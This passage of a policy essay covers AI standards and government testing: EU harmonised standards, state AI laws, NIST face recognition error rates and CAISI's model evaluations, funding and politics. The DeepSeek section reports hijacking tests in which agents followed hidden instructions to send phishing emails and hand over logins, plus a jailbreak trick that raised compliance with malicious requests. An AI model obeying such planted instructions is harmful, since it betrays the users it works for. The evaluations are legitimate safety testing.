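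In the European Union, the AI Act leaves much more to standards. It sets broad requirements for high-risk systems on matters such as accuracy, data quality and human oversight. Two private European bodies, CEN and CENELEC, write the technical detail at the European Commission's request. Once the Commission lists such a "harmonised" standard in the EU's Official Journal, a company that follows it is presumed to conform with the requirements it covers. Companies may use other methods, but they must then demonstrate conformity without that presumption.

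The Commission had asked for the standards by April 2025, and the standards bodies missed that deadline. In November 2025 the Commission proposed that the high-risk duties start some months after it confirmed that standards and other support were ready, with final deadlines that would apply even if they weren't. The amendment that took effect in July 2026 instead uses fixed dates: 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules. Late standards were a major cause of the delay, as the Commission's proposal shows. The delay also happened because many governments had been slow to name enforcement authorities and companies had lobbied for relief from the cost.

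| Instrument | Voluntary document | Legal effect | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado SB 24-205 | AI RMF and ISO/IEC 42001 | Benchmark for a required programme, and part of a defence | Repealed before it took effect |
| Texas HB 149 | Generative AI Profile | Condition for one version of a defence | In force |
| 2017 order on federal cybersecurity | Cybersecurity Framework | Duty for federal agencies | Private use of the framework still voluntary |
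| EU AI Act | Harmonised standards | Presumption of conformity | High-risk duties postponed |

### Substitute or foundation?

Critics argue that voluntary standards let legislators put off decisions. The European case supports them best, although legislators there had already passed a binding law. They lost control of its timetable by making companies' preparations depend on documents that private bodies had yet to write. The Cybersecurity Framework is weaker evidence because the Senate bill had already failed when NIST began work, though the framework may have eased the pressure to try again. Legislators in Colorado and Texas passed AI laws within two and a half years of the AI RMF's publication. Colorado's legislators later retreated under pressure from a lawsuit and complaints about cost, and I know of no evidence that they did so because companies were already following NIST.

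A related complaint is that industry shapes the standards. Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius, in *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), argued that much of the real rule-making would take place in the standards bodies, where consumer and civil rights groups have little influence. This is a serious problem when a standard sets how much bias or error is acceptable, but a minor one when it sets a file format. Colorado's first law limited the problem by requiring any substitute framework to match the law's own requirements. Texas has no such safeguard. In the cybersecurity case, industry's influence was less of a problem for the government because only federal agencies were bound, and the president could have ordered them to do more.

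The criticism that these arrangements reward paperwork draws heavily on the work of the sociologist Lauren Edelman. In *Working Law* (2016), she argued that American employers responded to civil rights law with policies and grievance procedures, and that judges came to accept these as evidence of fair treatment without asking whether they worked. The Texas clause could fail in the same way, since a company can substantially comply with the profile without reaching any particular error rate. Colorado's defence was somewhat better because the company also had to cure the violation. In Europe, much will depend on whether the finished standards contain tests that a product can fail. GAO's findings suggest that the problem also arises when the law offers no reward, since most of the responsible agencies could not link use of the Cybersecurity Framework to better security.

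Supporters of voluntary standards argue that they provide shared terms and a text that others can cite. *Towards an Approach for Evaluating the Impact of AI Standards* (Lane, 2024) summarises the similar case in NIST's own plan for AI standards, which is that standards help people agree on terminology, set norms for accountability and measure their systems in comparable ways. Colorado's legislators borrowed NIST's definitions of adversarial testing and red teaming instead of writing their own, and Texas borrowed a whole profile. The benefit is modest, because it is easier to agree on what a test is than on what result should count as a failure.

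Cybersecurity offers the best example of voluntary work that became lasting capacity. Federal inspectors general now organise their yearly reviews of agencies' security around the functions in NIST's Cybersecurity Framework. Agencies have to answer these reviews, and the auditors gain experience they can use the next year. The Colorado act might have produced something similar, with companies writing assessments and state lawyers learning to read them. But when the legislature deleted the act's citation of the AI Risk Management Framework, the state had gained no staff or case law from it. A reference to a voluntary document seems to build capacity mainly when officials have to check repeatedly what people did with it.

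### Measuring the effect of a standard

It is harder to establish whether such checking improves anything. Lane, an economist who wrote her paper for NIST, found no shared method for measuring whether AI standards achieve their goals of innovation and trust. She cites NIST's observation that most standards bodies don't track what happens to a standard after they finish it. In February 2024, an outside committee that advises NIST had recommended a project to develop such measures.

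Lane describes several obstacles to measuring the effect of a standard. Companies often use many standards at once, so it is hard to credit an improvement to one of them. The outcome also needs a valid measure, and a measure of bias that works for hiring may not work for farming or defence. Results from one industry may not hold in another. And because companies choose whether to adopt a voluntary standard, those that do may already have been better run.

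Suppose, with invented figures, that benefits offices that adopted the AI RMF now have chatbots that give 5% false answers, while the chatbots of other offices give 8%. The framework appears to have removed three percentage points. But if the rates a year earlier were 8% and 11%, both groups improved equally:

(5 − 8) − (8 − 11) = 0.

On these figures, the framework had no effect. The calculation assumes that the two groups would have improved equally without the framework, which is more plausible if an evaluator compares similar offices over several years. It also assumes that every office used the same test, and an evaluator would have to build that test first.

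Lane considers randomised trials the best evidence but recognises that they are not always possible. She suggests comparing companies before and after a standard appears, and collecting the first data while the standard is still in draft. The first Colorado act would have applied to employers whether or not they wanted a risk programme, so researchers could have compared hiring in Colorado with hiring in a neighbouring state before and after the start date. Under the new law, the attorney general must report each January from 2028 how many cases he brought and how many chances to cure he offered. Those figures will measure enforcement but not whether the decisions became fairer.

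## NIST's own tests of face recognition and advanced AI

NIST has run common tests of face recognition systems for more than twenty years. Anyone who wanted to compare the chatbots that different benefits offices use would first have to build such a test.

### Tests on photographs that vendors never see

To have a face recognition program tested, a developer sends NIST a compiled copy. Staff there run it on the agency's own computers against government photographs, such as mugshots and visa pictures, which the developer never sees. The developer therefore can't train the program on the test images, and NIST uses the same images for every program. Taking part is free and voluntary.

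The program compares two photographs and gives them a similarity score. If the score reaches a threshold, T, it reports a match. NIST already knows which pairs show the same person, so its staff can count two kinds of error:

False match rate = pairs of different people scoring T or more ÷ all pairs of different people

False non-match rate = pairs of the same person scoring below T ÷ all pairs of the same person

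Raising the threshold T produces fewer false matches but more false non-matches. A bank might turn away some real customers to keep out impostors, while mixing up a few cousins matters little in an album that sorts holiday pictures. A vendor's claim of 99% accuracy is of little use to buyers unless the vendor also gives both error rates at the same threshold.

False matches are a bigger problem in searches. An airport gate compares a traveller with one passport photograph, but police may compare a suspect with a million mugshots. At a false match rate of 1 in 100,000, such a search would turn up ten strangers on average:

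1,000,000 × 0.00001 = 10.

### Differences between groups

In 2019 Patrick Grother, Mei Ngan and Kayee Hanaoka of NIST published *Face Recognition Vendor Test Part 3* (NISTIR 8280). They tested 189 algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million images of 8.49 million people. The images came from mugshots, visa applications, applications for immigration benefits and border crossings. For each algorithm, they used the same threshold for everyone and calculated error rates by sex, age, and race or country of birth.

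False match rates often differed between groups by a factor of 10, and sometimes by more than 100. In the police example, a rate ten times higher would mean a hundred strangers instead of ten. Among the immigration photographs, rates were highest for people from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia, and lowest for Eastern Europeans. Several algorithms from China did well on East Asian faces, which suggests the training photographs matter. Women had more false matches than men. False non-match rates varied much less, usually by less than a factor of 3. A few search algorithms, including one of the most accurate, showed no detectable difference in false positives, so the differences were not inherent in the technology.

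The government had lacked this knowledge, even though its agencies already used face recognition. Overall accuracy has kept improving. In 2018 NIST reported that the best algorithms failed in 0.2% of searches of a database of 26.6 million photographs, compared with 4% in 2014. In 2025 the Japanese company NEC announced an error rate of 0.07% in NIST's search test with 12 million people. NIST now updates its results continually and still lists false match rates by sex, age and region of birth.

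Since July 2022, Virginia law has allowed police to use a face recognition product only if NIST has evaluated its algorithm and the algorithm found at least 98% of true matches on a relevant set of images. The algorithm must also show "minimal performance variations" between demographic groups. A vendor may still decline NIST's test, but then it can't sell to Virginia's police. But the statute sets no limit on false matches, and nearly any algorithm can find 98% of true matches if its threshold for declaring a match is low enough.

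The tests also measure only the software, so even a high score on mugshots cannot ensure that police look for other evidence before making an arrest. In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams for a theft he did not commit, after a face recognition search that used a blurry still from a shop's camera. Kashmir Hill reported in The New York Times that the software contained algorithms from NEC and Rank One Computing. NIST had tested products from both companies.

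### CAISI and its agreements

With a photograph, NIST knows the right answer. CAISI tests general-purpose AI models, for which even the right question can be unclear.

The Commerce Department created CAISI in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. In August 2024 the institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to major new models before and after their release. In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, renamed it CAISI and shifted its mandate towards national security and foreign AI, according to IFP.

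According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page, the centre's current mission includes making voluntary agreements with developers and running unclassified tests for risks such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons. It also includes guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad. This duty is awkward for a test laboratory, because a finding that an American model is dangerous would give foreign regulators a good argument for regulating it.

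Later agreements covered Google, Microsoft and xAI. In May 2026 the Commerce Department removed the section of its website about the agreements without explanation, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. Two sources told the publication that the testing continued.

### Testing DeepSeek

CAISI's best-known published work concerns DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. In September 2025 it compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks, which are fixed sets of scored tasks. Some of the tests covered hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads while working for someone else. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely to follow such instructions than the leading American models. The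 hijacked DeepSeek agents sent phishing emails and handed over login details in a simulated environment. When testers used a common trick for getting around safeguards, the same DeepSeek model answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

Lutnick used the announcement to say that "American AI dominates". His enthusiasm raises the question of whether CAISI could have published the opposite result, though it doesn't make the numbers wrong.

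CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro (2026) is somewhat reassuring. CAISI chose its tests before seeing the results, included tasks that neither developer could have downloaded and trained on, and reported that DeepSeek's model was cheaper to use than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks.

| Test | Tasks public? | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (science questions) | Yes | 96% | 90% |
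| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | Yes | 81% | 74% |
| PortBench (moving programs to another language) | No | 78% | 44% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | No, though a few outsiders may have seen them | 79% | 46% |

To combine such results, CAISI borrowed a method from school examinations, called item response theory. It treats each model as a student with an ability θ and each task as a question with a difficulty δ. The probability that the model solves the task is

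p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

A model succeeds half the time on a task whose difficulty equals its ability. CAISI's statisticians find the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results, then convert the abilities to a scale on which every 200 points roughly triples the odds of success. DeepSeek V4 scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1260, each with an uncertainty of 28. GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time on a task that DeepSeek solves half the time.

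DeepSeek's own figures placed V4 level with American models released about two months earlier. CAISI estimated that it was about eight months behind. The hidden tasks also call for different skills, so the difference doesn't prove that DeepSeek trained on public test questions. But an official who had only DeepSeek's figures would have had a much higher opinion of the model, and CAISI's figures are directly relevant to policy towards China, such as export controls.

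### What CAISI can't yet measure

Keller, Steed and Bergman write in *Accelerating AI Innovation Through Measurement Science*, a post on CAISI's research blog, that many AI evaluations "do not precisely articulate what has been measured". A score on mathematics problems, for example, may not measure mathematical reasoning. Two difficulties from the AI RMF are still among their open questions: predicting real-world results from earlier tests, and comparing AI with people. They also ask how to detect whether a model has already seen the test questions and how to state all the sources of uncertainty.

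Scores from different evaluators are hard to compare even on familiar tests. CAISI's scores on SWE-Bench Verified tend to be lower than those of other evaluators, probably because the evaluators give the model different instructions, supporting software and computing budgets. Like the benefits office's error rate, these scores aren't traceable.

CAISI is still working on its evaluation methods. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), published on 24 November, requests comments on draft guidance about uplift, which is how much an AI system improves what people can do. Uplift is the concern behind fears about biological weapons, where it matters more whether a model helps a novice in a laboratory than how well it does on exams.

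Another part of NIST has applied the design of the face recognition tests to other kinds of AI. Its AI Technology Evaluation, which NIST (2026) announced on 27 July, began that month with three image-analysis tasks in quantum science, genomics and public safety. Outsiders can submit a private dataset with a task, or a model for NIST to test. NIST keeps the data hidden and will publish named models' scores with their uncertainties. NIST (2026) plans hundreds of tests, but the programme opened with results from a single model, and its growth depends on staff and volunteers. If it reaches that size, a state could submit certified questions about its benefit rules, and its offices could compare chatbots on the same test.

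### A classified process

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, after officials became alarmed by the ability of Anthropic's Mythos model to carry out cyberattacks. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), requires the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) to develop a classified way of benchmarking AI models' cyber capabilities. They must consult the commerce secretary, acting through NIST's director, on the design. But the NSA's director decides which models are powerful enough to count as "covered frontier models", and the order does not list NIST among those to consult on that decision.

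Developers may give the government access to such models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The order rules out using this process to create a mandatory licence.

A week later, The Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while agencies implemented the order, as Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* recounts. Some officials thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI already did. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, notes that the administration has cut the staff of CISA, one of the new lead agencies, by a third.

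The halt to publication was partial. CAISI published a 21-page assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released two weeks after the order. On 23 July, CAISI and its British counterpart, UK AISI, released *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Kimi K3, another Chinese model, never gained full control of the target software in 41 attempts to exploit known flaws, while the best American models averaged 20 successes. It did complete a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network in one of ten attempts.

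Both exceptions concern foreign models, and CAISI seems to have published less even about those. In December 2025 NIST still reported how closely a Chinese model followed the Communist Party's positions. Khanna (2026), writing to Lutnick as the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, asked why CAISI had reportedly stopped publishing such results. The administration's AI Action Plan had requested them. Republicans also objected. Senator Ted Budd argues in his office's *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026) that the reports help American researchers and warn businesses about insecure Chinese models.

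There are good reasons to keep some of this work secret, because a detailed cyber test can help attackers and developers can train on a published one. NIST withholds its face photographs so that developers can't train on them. But it publishes its method, the error rates and the names of the vendors, so a vendor can dispute a result and a legislature can cite one. The testing framework under the order is much more secret. The administration finalised it in August and had not released it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the administration later refused to hand over key documents despite an agreement that followed a lawsuit.

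### Closer to the White House

CAISI also lost two directors in 2026. In April the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he started. Transformer attributes this partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after about three months, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, also became CAISI's acting head.

In November two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISI's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The story, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), reports that critics fear the White House could alter or mute findings to please the technology industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money.

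CAISI would benefit from more prominence, because its tests are of little use to the government if nobody with power reads the results. Fall reportedly received a briefing on the technical capabilities of an Anthropic model that the government restricted in 2026, and his office seems to have tested the model days before it went offline. But Transformer reports that the evaluations had little influence on the decision, which it describes as a contest between presidential advisers and business leaders.

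Britain's AI Security Institute, however, has influence in government and still publishes its findings. Its chief technology officer also advises the prime minister on AI. In Washington, the White House had removed a director and officials had restricted publication months before the Associated Press story, and no extra money had arrived. So far the evidence favours the critics, although the account of the new reporting line comes from two anonymous sources and nobody has shown that officials changed a test result.

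### How much money CAISI has

Published figures for CAISI's budget range from $10 million to $84 million because they measure different things.

| Amount | What it is | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | The most CAISI could receive under the 2026 spending act | Law since January 2026 |
| About $15 million | The same money plus half of a two-year loan | The loan covered fiscal years 2025 and 2026 |
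| $20 million a year | Funding authorised for 2027 to 2032 in a House bill | Approved only in committee |
| $27 million | The president's request for 2027 | Not enacted |
| $84 million | IFP's estimate of what all CAISI's tasks would cost | A think tank's proposal |

Federal Budget IQ reports that the spending act set aside at least $55 million for NIST's work on AI, including up to $10 million for CAISI. The loan from the government's Technology Modernization Fund added $10 million over two years. Fiscal year 2026 ended on 30 September, so CAISI's funding may now be back to about $10 million.

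This also explains why two comparisons with Britain differ. The Associated Press counted $10 million and put the British institute's budget at about eight times that. Transformer counted $15 million and wrote "almost six times". Both imply a British budget of roughly $80 million to $90 million, close to IFP's estimate for a fully equipped CAISI. IFP was arguing for more money, but it checked its estimate against staffing at comparable organisations. It also costed a minimal version at $26 million, about what the president requested.

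The House bill, H.R. 9363, would write the centre into law as part of NIST. The science committee approved it unanimously on 25 June, and its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, withdrew an amendment to raise the authorised amount to $100 million a year, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). AIP's *AI Security and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), a bill tracker, lists no later action. The bill will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it by early January 2027. Even if it passes, Congress would have to provide the money in a separate act, because an authorisation only permits spending.

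That separate act is also unfinished. The House committee's version for 2027 would cut NIST's funding by about $160 million, according to Hill Heat's *Full Committee Markup of Fiscal Year 2027 Commerce, Justice, Science* (2026), and the Senate committee was still preparing its own version in November. Congress has passed a stopgap that lasts until 11 December, according to Smith's *House Clears FY2027 CR, Now to the President* (2026). Stopgaps usually continue the previous year's funding.

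A legal basis would make CAISI harder to abolish and might help it recruit, but it wouldn't by itself protect unwelcome findings. The Bureau of Standards had a founding statute in 1953, and its director still nearly lost his job over AD-X2.

IFP also supports the EPIC Act (unrelated to the privacy group), which would create a nonprofit NIST Foundation. Companies and charities could use it to pay for fellowships and joint projects that federal funding rules make difficult. This could bring in expensive specialists, but AI developers would be likely donors, and CAISI tests their products. The foundation would need strict rules to keep donors from influencing the choice of tests.

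### What testing by consent can achieve

Companies volunteer for NIST's tests and can decline them. Amazon sold face recognition to police but did not submit its product for the 2019 study, so the largest study of its kind did not cover it. With advanced AI, the developer's consent also affects how thoroughly the government can test a model. For the Kimi K3 comparison, testers used American models with their safeguards switched off to measure the most the models could do. Only the developer of a closed model can legitimately grant that access.

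CAISI can examine many Chinese models without their makers' permission because they are open-weight, meaning anyone can download and test them. Its access to the strongest American models depends on good relations with the companies that make them. A developer can end the cooperation if it dislikes the terms, or release a model despite a finding it dislikes. Transformer points out that neither companies nor other federal agencies are legally obliged to listen to CAISI.

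Voluntary testing can still develop the skills a regulator would need. CAISI's staff have learned to build hidden tests, run models from several developers under the same conditions and estimate the uncertainty of the results. Without these skills from the start, a regulator with the power to demand access would have to rely on the companies' own engineers.

Virginia's legislature made voluntary tests mandatory without giving NIST any new power. Congress could similarly bar federal agencies from buying an AI agent that follows hidden malicious instructions in more than a set share of CAISI's tests. Congress would have to choose the share, and CAISI would have to publish enough of its method for a rejected vendor to challenge the score. A purchasing rule based on the NSA's classified benchmark would be much harder to contest, because the vendor might never learn how it had failed.
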